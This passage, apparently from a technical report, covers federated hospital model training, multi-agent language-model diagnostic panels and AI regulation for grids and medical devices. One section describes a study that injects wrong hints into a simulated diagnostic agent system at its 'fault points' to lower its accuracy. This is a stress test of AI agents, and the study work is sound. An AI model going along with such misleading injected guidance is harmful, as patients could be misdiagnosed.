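During EXAM's training, the server kept the version with the best average score across institutions. This can favour a version that performs badly at one hospital. Suppose one version has AUCs of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.75 at three hospitals, and another has 0.88, 0.87 and 0.86. The first has the higher average, 0.88 against 0.87, but requiring a minimum AUC of 0.85 at every hospital would rule it out.

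Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, warns that joint training can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy. A poster by Manjah, Remacle and colleagues, *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, shows why evaluations should report the lowest site score as well as the mean. In one test on hospital records split into artificial sites, ordinary averaging gave a mean score of 0.806 and a lowest score of 0.757. When each site kept part of the model to itself, the mean rose to 0.831 and the lowest score rose further, to 0.822. In the other two tests, ordinary averaging did slightly better on both measures.

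A floor should also include a comparison between the joint model and what each hospital could do alone. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) reports this comparison for 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Joint training raised the AUC by an average of about 0.06 for a neural network, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The large gains were mostly in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. A big hospital may gain almost nothing and still take on the risk of other members' errors.

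Small hospitals have the most to gain, but a performance floor is hardest to check there. The smallest hospital in the Brazilian study had 86 patients. If it set aside a fifth of them for testing, as EXAM's sites did, it would test the model on about 17. One of EXAM's sites had only two severe cases in its test results, so the share the model found could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A small hospital could combine its results with those of similar hospitals, or keep counting errors after it starts using the model.

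### Leaving and rolling back

A hospital should be able to refuse a project, leave it later, and return to an older version of the model if a new one does worse. FLIP handles refusal well because each hospital approves each project separately, and since September 2026 the platform's central administrators cannot approve a project on a hospital's behalf. The trial between the UK and Thailand took place before that change.

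Leaving is harder because a hospital's past updates remain mixed into the weights. Suppose a hospital joins after round 50 and leaves after round 200. To remove its influence reliably, the others have to restore the version saved after round 50 and repeat the next 150 rounds without that hospital. The new model may be worse for them, by an amount that is hard to predict. In October 2026, Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues wrote in *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data* that no study had yet measured the effect of one new centre joining a swarm.

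Returning to an older version requires saved copies, test results for each copy at each hospital, and a trustworthy record of who contributed to each one. FLIP attaches a list of participating sites to each finished model, but whoever packages the model writes the list, and the server does not verify it. Each hospital also has to decide for itself whether to roll back, since an update can help 19 hospitals and harm the twentieth. A later section covers how regulators treat medical software that changes in this way.

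This works only while the consortium controls all copies of the model. EXAM's developers released the model publicly by the end of October 2020. A hospital that withdrew after that could have kept its data out of future versions, but not out of copies people had already downloaded.

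## Panels of language models that diagnose patients

A language-model panel collects several opinions on a patient from one model or a few. It imitates meetings where hospital specialists discuss a difficult patient and a surgeon may notice something that a cardiologist missed. A panel works only if its members make different mistakes, and agents built on the same model often make the same ones.

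In most panels, each agent is given a role and then analyses the case. In some systems, the agents can also question the patient or order tests. They then read one another's analyses, or a summary of them, and may change their answers. Finally, an orchestrating agent combines their opinions into one answer.

### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe Microsoft's panel, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). One language model plays all five members:

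- Dr Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart.
- Dr Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr Stewardship proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

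After each debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel, running on the same model, considered poisons that a patient could find in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. It reached the right diagnosis for $795.

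The test used 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. Each began with a summary of two or three sentences. A second language model, the gatekeeper, had the full case file and released a finding only when the panel asked for it. If the panel ordered a test that the article did not mention, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the panel was on the wrong track. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

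A third model graded the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counted as correct, meaning the patient's treatment would be largely the same. When doctors graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the model on only five.

The cost measure adds $300 for each visit to a doctor and the price of each test ordered, taken from a US health system's 2023 price list. Consecutive questions count as one visit if no test is ordered between them. The measure leaves out pain, risk and delay, so a biopsy adds only its price.

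| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked through a text chat and could not use search engines, language models or other outside sources, partly because the answers are online. They spent about 12 minutes on each case. In their normal work, most would have looked things up, asked a colleague or referred the patient to a specialist. The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the table gives the AI results for all 304. This probably didn't favour the AI, which tended to do better on the newer cases.

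The comparison with physicians also provides little evidence about the effect of panels, because o3 alone led the physicians by 58.7 percentage points and the best configuration led them by 65.6. For o3, the gain from a single panel without a budget was not statistically significant, but the gain from combining several panels was. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain across all models was 11 points.

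With o3, the panel's clearest benefit was lower spending on tests, but even that may come partly from the instructions. The lone model's prompt called for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis and did not mention cost, while one of the panel's five roles was to save money. A fairer test would give the lone model the same advice about cost.

All the patients in these cases were ill, usually with something rare or hard to recognise, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. They state that their results do not establish its value in real care.

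### Tests on cases and trials with doctors

Another test on published cases also favoured panels. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, had eight models write specialist opinions and then a joint report on 190 cases from the same journal. The joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's first opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. A language model calibrated against doctors' ratings of 110 other cases did the scoring. The joint reports took more computation, so the gain may come from extra drafting and revision rather than the exchange of views.

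Bokov and colleagues review three randomised trials that each tested an AI assistant working with a doctor, not a panel of models. In the first, by Goh and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second (2025), doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In the third, by Everett and colleagues (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

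The doctors in these trials worked through written cases, so the trials don't measure what happens to patients. A prospective trial of a panel would have to enrol patients before anyone knew their diagnosis and follow their treatment and recovery. It would also include the healthy people missing from the journal cases.

### When several agents beat one

Panels help most clearly when there is a lot of separate work to divide. In a 2026 workload study, a multi-agent system got 90.6% of clinical tasks right when it had 5 to do and 65.3% when it had 80, which still left about 28 wrong. A single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6% over the same range. The benefit comes from dividing the tasks among agents, not from having several agents discuss one patient.

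Discussion among models has a weaker record. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested six multi-agent systems and a single model on the same questions, drawn from three text and three medical image datasets. Within each comparison, the system and the single model used the same underlying model. The multi-agent system scored higher in 57 of the 144 comparisons, the same in 17 and lower in 70. Averaged over all the datasets and models, the single model got 73.7% right, and the six systems ranged from 70.2% to 74.3%. Each comparison used about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points in any one of them could be due to chance.

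The results depended on the task. On MedXpertQA, a set of hard questions that need multi-step reasoning, the systems won 13 comparisons and lost 6. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, they won 6 and lost 16. The single models already scored between 81% and 94% on MedQA, so the systems had less room to improve on those scores and more room to fall below them.

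A fair comparison should also give the single model as much computation as the panel, most simply by asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) compared this method, using five answers, with a three-agent panel that called the model nine times. On MedQA, the panel was less accurate with all three models tested, by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points, though the smallest difference could be chance. On Vietnamese medical questions, the two methods did about equally well, and the panel used roughly twice as much text.

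Discussion also doesn't reliably remove invented facts. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) tested four models, each alone and in three panel designs. Collaboration increased hallucination in some models and reduced it in one, the model that was best at correcting its own text. This makes sense because an agent in such a panel mostly revises text written by another copy of the same model.

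### The arithmetic of agreement

The argument for a panel usually rests on a simple calculation. Suppose three agents each answer correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

A panel of three agents, each right 80% of the time, reaches the correct diagnosis by majority vote 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent. If the agents always make their errors on the same cases, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the second and third agents don't improve accuracy.

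Whether the agents err independently matters more when all three agree. If each is wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, they all give the same wrong answer in at most 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases and the right answer in 51.2%, so a unanimous panel is right at least 98.5% of the time. If they always make the same errors, every answer is unanimous and one in five is wrong. A doctor who sees three matching opinions can't tell which situation applies.

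In data from Nguyen and colleagues, the model Qwen3-32B answered 82.9% of MedQA questions correctly in a single attempt. If three agents with that accuracy made errors independently, their majority would be right on about 92% of questions, and all three would be wrong on about 0.5%. The actual majority was right on 84.1% of questions, and all three agents agreed on a wrong answer on 8.2%, about 16 times as often as independence predicts. The agents had different roles and had not yet seen one another's answers, so these shared errors came from the model.

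Discussion made matters worse. Each agent read a summary of all three analyses and voted again. The table gives the results on MedQA.

| Model | Unanimous before discussion | Of these, correct | Unanimous after discussion | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2% | 89.9% | 96.8% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.3% | 94.0% | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 70.9% |

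The agents agreed more often, but their agreement was a less reliable sign that the answer was right. Although the final vote looks the same in both situations, the answer was right in 81% to 94% of cases when the agents had been unanimous from the start, and in only 58% to 63% when they had started with a two-to-one split and then become unanimous.

Agreement became less informative after discussion because dissenting agents often gave in even when they were right. Across both sets of questions, an agent that was alone in having the right answer switched to the majority's wrong one 59% to 72% of the time. A lone agent with a wrong answer adopted the majority's answer 63% to 78% of the time, so being right made an agent only slightly less likely to switch. When Nguyen and colleagues simulated a panel in which only the wrong dissenters switched, agreement remained about as informative as before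 the discussion. Reaching consensus is therefore harmless if the agents change their minds for good reasons.

Even with a panel of three different models, Nguyen and colleagues found that agreement on the Vietnamese questions again became less informative after discussion. Agreement between two different models that answer separately is still a useful signal, and it needs only two calls.

### An audit of the discussion

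A panel can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, or drop a right answer that one agent had. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, argues that evaluations should test whether collaboration adds independent evidence, resolves disagreements and sends suitable cases to a human. Zhu and colleagues built the tool MedAgentAudit for this purpose.

They first collected 3,600 records of discussions from the six systems. A language model looked for errors in 720 of them, and two clinical experts sorted its findings into ten types of failure. Two experts then labelled 360 other records independently and found no failure outside the ten types.

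Next, an auditor based on the model Gemini-3-Flash followed 14,400 runs, covering 100 questions for each combination of system, dataset and model. It checked for particular failures at set points without interfering in the discussion. The table gives the share of audited cases in which each failure occurred at least once. Not every system has every stage, so the number of audited cases varies.

| Stage | Failure | Cases affected |
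|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Inventing or misreading facts | 16.63% |
| Reading the case | Not using the image or text that the question requires | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Choosing specialists who do not fit the case | 22.71% |
| Discussion | Giving general comments instead of specialist reasoning | 42.73% |
| Discussion | Repeating first views without adding anything | 98.42% |
| Discussion | Leaving a direct conflict unresolved | 9.33% |
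| Decision | Dropping a correct minority view | 5.11% |
| Decision | Authority bias | 28.76% |
| Decision | Ignoring contradictions in the reasoning | 5.48% |
| Decision | Changing the answer between rounds without new information | 18.53% |

Authority bias occurs when the orchestrating agent accepts a claim because of the speaker's role, or because the claim is long and technical, without checking it against the case. Trusting a claim because of the speaker's role is especially unjustified here, since the "radiologist" and the "surgeon" are the same model with different instructions.

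Zhu and colleagues checked the auditor on 400 examples. For each type of failure, they used 20 examples where the auditor had reported the failure and 20 where it had not. Three clinical experts judged each example without seeing the auditor's finding, and the majority decided. The experts found a failure in only 6 of the 200 examples the auditor had passed, but they rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had reported. The true rates may therefore be somewhat lower than those in the table. The experts sometimes disagreed, which is understandable when judging whether an answer contains enough specialist reasoning.

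In 98.42% of cases, at least one agent repeated its view at some point, but the rate for individual checks was lower, at 86.89%. Repetition does no harm when the first view was right. The 98.42% figure is still good evidence that the later rounds seldom work as a second opinion.

The 5.11% figure understates a serious problem, because most cases had no correct minority view to drop. Nguyen and colleagues counted only the questions that exactly one of three agents initially answered correctly, and their panels' final answers were wrong on 65% to 78% of those questions.

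Authority bias appeared in 35% of first-round summaries and 69% of third-round ones. Zhu and colleagues describe this as bias that strengthens over time. Part of the rise may reflect harder cases, since only 96 summaries came from a third round and about 4,800 from the first.

### How three specialists agreed on the wrong disease

One audited case concerns a baby who was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures, jaundice and an enlarged liver and spleen after starting on baby foods. The MedAgents system, running on the model Qwen-3, had to identify the missing enzyme.

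The system chose agents for paediatrics, genetics and neonatology, all sensible for this patient. All three diagnosed galactosaemia, a disorder in which the body cannot process a sugar that comes from the lactose in milk. They gave the same reason, that baby foods had introduced lactose into the diet.

That reason is false. Breast milk and ordinary formula contain plenty of lactose, so a baby with galactosaemia would normally become ill soon after birth. This baby became ill only after weaning, which points to hereditary fructose intolerance, an inability to process the sugar in fruit.

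The orchestrating agent could have caught the error by comparing the explanation with the timing in the case. Instead, it wrote in its summary that "all three specialists" agreed and that neonatology "further supports" the diagnosis. The final answer was galactosaemia. A doctor who acted on it might have stopped the baby's milk and kept giving the fruit that was causing the illness.

All three agents used the same model and made the same mistake. Because none of them dissented, neither a majority vote nor a rule to protect minority opinions would have helped.

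Other cases show why a fixed rule for settling disagreements doesn't work either. In one, the radiology agent correctly reported that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but the orchestrating agent sided with the cardiology and internal medicine agents because they outnumbered it. In another, the orchestrating agent sided with the radiology agent against two others because of the radiology agent's title. In both cases, looking at the scan again was the sound way to settle the question.

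### Misleading hints from outside

A panel may also have to deal with a mistaken doctor. In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated this with agents based on GPT-4.1. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five more. After every turn, the doctor agent gave its current best diagnosis.

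Liu and colleagues looked for the moments when this diagnosis changed most sharply, which they call fault points. They inserted a hint at these points to consider a certain medical specialty or type of disease. A program that had the correct diagnosis wrote the hints, so no real doctor took part.

On 50 cases, the system got 50% right without hints. Correct hints raised accuracy to 56%, or 60% if they included reasons. Wrong hints lowered accuracy to 48%, one case fewer than without hints. The gains are unsurprising because a correct hint gives away part of the answer.

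Wrong hints lowered accuracy more in a group of 25 cases that had fault points in both the patient and the specialist conversations. Accuracy in this group was 60% (15 cases) without hints and 32% (8 cases) after a wrong hint during the patient conversation. With wrong hints in both conversations, it was 36% to 40%. The sample is small, and these cases may be unusually unstable because the diagnosis had changed sharply in both conversations, but they are also the kind of case a doctor is most likely to consult a panel about.

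Wrong hints also led the doctor agent to order more tests and to disagree more often with the specialist, and both are useful warning signs. Even correct hints sometimes led the doctor agent to settle on a diagnosis early and skip the specialist.

### STAGE-Med and early agreement

A panel can go wrong before any vote if an early guess decides which tests it orders. In *STAGE-Med*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe a patient with pancreatitis. One existing panel recruited a liver specialist after a scan showed something near the liver, and another looked for a bleed in the gut because of an abnormal blood count. Both then used their limited number of questions on the wrong organ.

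STAGE-Med tries to prevent this by limiting what each agent may do. One agent can only ask about the patient's history, one can only order laboratory tests, and one can only order scans. These three share their findings and keep a joint list of the five most likely diagnoses. A fourth agent can ask for anything, but it works alone, without seeing the others' findings or list.

At the end, the system combines the two lists with the formula:

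score = 1 / (60 + rank on the first list) + 1 / (60 + rank on the second list)

A diagnosis scores nothing from a list that omits it. A diagnosis ranked fifth on both lists scores 2/65, or about 0.031, while one ranked first on a single list scores 1/61, or about 0.016. Any diagnosis on both lists therefore outscores any diagnosis on only one. Agreement still decides the result, but the two lists that must agree come from separate investigations.

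Li and colleagues tested the system on 500 patient records from a Boston hospital, using only data from the first day of each stay. If an agent ordered a test that the patient's doctors had not performed, it got no result. This avoids the invented results in Microsoft's test, but an agent gains nothing by ordering a useful test that the real doctors missed.

The accuracy score averages how often the five final guesses include the right broad group of diseases and how often they include the right narrower category. All the systems ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-72B. The number of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, roughly determines the cost of running it.

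| System | Accuracy score | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 37.0% | 12,347 |
| MedAgents panel | 30.2% | 21,962 |
| MAC discussion panel | 36.2% | 62,163 |
| Four agents without restrictions | 38.3% | 49,193 |
| STAGE-Med | 43.6% | 26,583 |

The single agent beat both discussion panels at a fraction of the cost. STAGE-Med beat every alternative, and extra computation alone doesn't explain its lead, since three unrestricted agents with four times as many steps reached only 38.0%. The restricted agents alone scored 38.4% and the free agent alone 34.5%, so most of the gain came from combining them. Li and colleagues did not measure early agreement directly, but the results fit their explanation.

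The scores are still low for clinical use. On the narrower measure, STAGE-Med's five guesses included the right category for 33.8% of patients. An agent that received only the patient's main complaint and basic details did so for 20.8%. A newer model would probably do better, but the two investigations would still share its errors.

### Limits for a diagnostic panel

Since a typical panel has no cost function, its safety limits have to be rules about what it shows and when it must stop.

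The panel should record each agent's answer before any discussion and show those answers to the clinician, including the dissenting ones. This takes almost no extra work, because the agents produce the answers anyway. Nguyen and colleagues found that a panel could stop whenever its first three answers matched and stay within 0.4 percentage points of the full procedure's accuracy.

Each finding should link to the line in the record, or the part of the image, that it came from. One audited panel had to identify a bone in a photograph. One agent gave the right answer but mistook a white specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents accepted the clamp as fact, and the panel unanimously gave the wrong answer. A link to the label would have let a person spot the mistake in seconds. It would not have helped the baby with fructose intolerance, because the error in that case was in the reasoning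 from correct facts.

The panel also needs to be allowed to abstain, with a good rule for when to do so. Suppose it receives 1,000 exam questions and may pass 200 to a doctor. With Qwen3-32B, choosing those 200 by the agents' first votes leaves about 82 errors among the other 800. Choosing them by the votes after discussion leaves about 124, and choosing them at random leaves about 134. Using the later votes therefore loses most of the benefit of abstaining. Even the better rule leaves about one in ten of the panel's answers wrong, because it can't detect mistakes that all the agents share.

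The decision should stay with a clinician, but a clinician's approval offers little protection if it is automatic. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. They also cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues (2023) in which AI-written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

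A clinician who reads a confident, unanimous summary first may adopt it, just as a dissenting agent does. Hospitals could ask clinicians to write down their own diagnosis before they see the panel's, which would keep at least one opinion independent. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so clinicians could go first without losing that benefit.

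## What the rules require in energy and health

The law determines whether a network company must add a safety layer or a hospital must ask clinicians for their own diagnosis first. As of December 2026, the rules that bind operators are mostly older ones on grid reliability and medical devices. A few newer rules for AI already apply, such as the EU's duty to support staff's understanding of AI and New York's order that utilities list their AI systems. But most safety requirements written for AI are voluntary or not yet in force.

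### Voluntary guidance for AI in physical plant

Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment, such as the controllers in a substation. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published guidance on using AI in these systems, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security agency, the US National Security Agency and others. The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties.

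The guidance has four principles:

1. Understand the risks that AI adds, and train staff to deal with them.
2. Check that AI suits the task, the plant's data and its existing equipment.
3. Assign responsibility for the system, and test it before and during use.
4. Build in human oversight and a safe way to fail.

Under the second principle, operators should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. For the systems in earlier sections, that means comparing learned inverter control with droop control, and learned switching with a one-step search. NSA (2025) is stricter in its press release, which advises operators to adopt AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

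The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. The agencies expect language models to be used mainly in business networks, on data exported from the plant, and smaller predictive models to be used closer to the equipment. This would leave room for the grid-study assistants described earlier, but it counts against letting a language model choose switching actions or battery settings on a live grid.

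Human oversight is harder to apply. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. But the 38 inverter agents on the largest voltage benchmark take 18,240 actions a day, about one every five seconds, which is too many for a person to approve individually. For systems that change control settings themselves, the agencies suggest safety thresholds, independent sensors and defined points at which a person steps in. An operator would then supervise the limits within which the agents act.

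If the AI performs badly, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set the threshold for this in advance, add AI failures to their emergency procedures, and ensure staff keep their manual skills. For inverters, the obvious fallback is droop control. The guidance does not address what happens when one owner's inverters fall back while other owners' inverters keep running learned policies. Those policies would then operate alongside droop-controlled inverters, which their training may not have included.

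Testing should start on separate test equipment, then move to more realistic setups that include real hardware, and only then to the working plant. Operators should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, which matters for tools like AINETUS that warn of rare failures. They should require suppliers to disclose where a product contains AI, report signs that the AI may act wrongly, and let the operator switch it off.

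The guidance is least detailed on closed-loop control, in which a program acts on equipment and then responds to the result. Both of its worked examples concern predictive maintenance, where a program only recommends repairs. It also favours sending data out of the plant network without giving the AI a way back in. This suits an advisory tool, but a controller has to send commands back. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards are mostly written for office computing, so an operator can't simply buy a certified product.

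### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for grids and medical software have not yet taken effect. They will apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. AI is also high-risk in products that need an outside safety assessment under EU product law, including much diagnostic software.

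*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two starting dates for high-risk systems.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law, including medical device law, already gives equal protection and AI Act duties can be reduced |
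| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for safety components in electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, not just the units already sold. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of an inverter model in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give an earlier cut-off, 2 August 2026, but the adopted law replaced it. It is not obvious whether retraining a policy counts as a significant change in design.

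Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act require the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, build in automatic logging, and make the system accurate and robust enough for its purpose. People must be able to understand its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs for at least six months.

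For electricity, providers assess their own compliance. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if an inverter's policy holds the voltage too low for a week and then trains on that week's data, it may learn that low voltage is normal. The developer would have to prevent this through measures such as training on checked data or keeping a fixed voltage target. The rule fits a single system learning from its own data well, but it is less clear how it applies when one company's inverters change the voltages that another company's inverters learn from.

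Continued learning does not always trigger a new assessment. Under Recital 128 of the Act, automatic changes to a system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. Other changes that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, legally make the system a new one.

### Which grid systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the high-risk category narrowly. A system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and systems that only inform, support or optimise are excluded. The user must also be an organisation that a member state has designated as a critical entity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the same system falls outside the category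 if any other organisation uses it.

The draft's electricity examples are hard to reconcile. It classifies a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability. But it excludes systems that detect anomalies for a human operator to check, and systems that warn the control room of a coming outage when that warning is one of several precautions. Advisory tools such as GridOptions and AINETUS would probably not count as high-risk.

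A controller that sends commands is harder to classify. Suppose a company sells a learned inverter policy to reduce power losses, with a neural-network safety layer that keeps voltage within limits. The safety layer seems to be a safety component because its purpose is protective, while the policy seems to be optimisation even though it is more likely to cause an overvoltage. The European Union addressed part of this problem in the omnibus, which it adopted after the draft guidelines. The amended Act excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation or convenience, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A loss-reducing policy that could damage equipment and start fires might therefore count as a safety component.

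The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until a case reaches the court, providers classify their own systems under the supervision of national authorities.

### What applies to grids in the United States

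The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards that are mandatory once federal regulators approve them. The standards require transmission operators to keep the grid within its operating limits and staff their control rooms with certified people. These duties apply whatever software the operator uses, so a company can't excuse an overloaded line by blaming a learned controller.

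NERC's publications on AI offer operators information but create no such duties. The American Public Power Association says a NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations discusses the many new products and the growing complexity of the grid. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a submission to the US Department of Energy, focuses on AI's potential benefits for reliability.

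Federal reliability law also excludes local distribution, where most rooftop inverters are. There, state regulators and the network company's connection rules matter more.

New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common governance frameworks. The order opens an inquiry and does not report findings, although Utility Dive calls it an audit. The commission's concerns include invented information, cyberattacks and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

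This order is binding. An inventory is a sensible first step because a regulator can't supervise systems it doesn't know about. But a list of each utility's own systems would probably miss customers' inverters with learned controls, even when they affect the utility's voltage. It could also include two controllers on the same feeder without showing that they affect each other.

### Diagnostic software and planned updates

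The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Federal law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge, and give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

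A panel that reads X-rays therefore falls under FDA regulation. One that works only from text, as MAI-DxO did, might qualify for the exemption, depending mostly on the last condition. A transcript of the agents' discussion seems to give doctors a basis they can review, but a doctor without the relevant knowledge could read it all and miss an error. In the case of the baby with fructose intolerance, for example, all three agents gave the same false reason.

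A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Software that improves with new data could require repeated reviews under this rule. In December 2022, Congress therefore gave the FDA authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified updates without a new submission each time. The FDA's guidance on AI devices recommends that the plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

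Suppose a model detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new hospitals if the new version still finds at least 92% of cases and does not get worse by more than two percentage points for any age group. If a version finds only 91%, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Adding tuberculosis detection would need a new submission because the plan covers only pneumonia.

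Such a plan could solve part of the rollback problem for models that hospitals train together. It could require that each update be tested against a minimum standard at every hospital, and that any hospital where it fails keep the old version. The consortium would still need one organisation to act as the manufacturer and be responsible for the device, even though no member can inspect all the training data.

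### A feeder with inverters from several owners

Suppose two companies sell inverters with learned controllers to customers on the same feeder. Without correction, midday voltage would reach 1.06 per unit. Each company tests its fleet with the other fleet inactive and finds that it lowers the voltage by 0.06, to 1.00. When both fleets run, the voltage falls by 0.12 to 0.94, below the limit of 0.95. Both companies' test reports are accurate, but neither covers the two fleets running together.

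The table shows how the burden of proof is divided. An aggregator is a company that runs many customers' devices together.

| Party | What it has to show | What nobody clearly asks it to show |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter manufacturer | Each model meets the technical standard for connection | Its policy is safe alongside another manufacturer's |
| Household | The equipment and settings are approved | How the policy behaves |
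| Aggregator | In the EU, proper use and oversight, if the system is high-risk | How its fleet affects other fleets |
| Network company | Customers' voltage stays within limits | How policies it doesn't own will behave after retraining |

The network company is responsible for the result but may not know which inverters are learning. Under the EU's draft guidelines, the household's inverter is not high-risk, because a household is not a critical entity. An aggregator might be a critical entity. An aggregator that substantially modifies a high-risk system, for instance by retraining the policies beyond what the manufacturer planned, takes on the provider's duties. The original manufacturer must then provide documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

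Article 15 of the AI Act requires systems to be resilient to faults that arise from interaction with other systems. Article 72 requires providers to analyse, after sale and where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems. These duties suit a fleet of systems that one company designed to work together, because that company has all the systems' policies and can test them together.

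Rival fleets on one feeder don't coordinate and interact only because they share a wire. The Act requires companies to share information along the supply chain, from the maker of a component to the company that builds it into a product, but neither manufacturer here supplies the other. Each needs the other's policy to analyse the interaction properly, and neither has a duty to disclose it. If one manufacturer retrains its inverters, the other's test results may be out of date within a day, and nobody has to tell the other company.

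### A diagnostic panel whose supplier replaces the models

Responsibility is clearer when a panel is sold as one product, because its manufacturer has to show that the whole panel works, however many models it contains. But the manufacturer may rent those models from suppliers that replace them on their own schedule.

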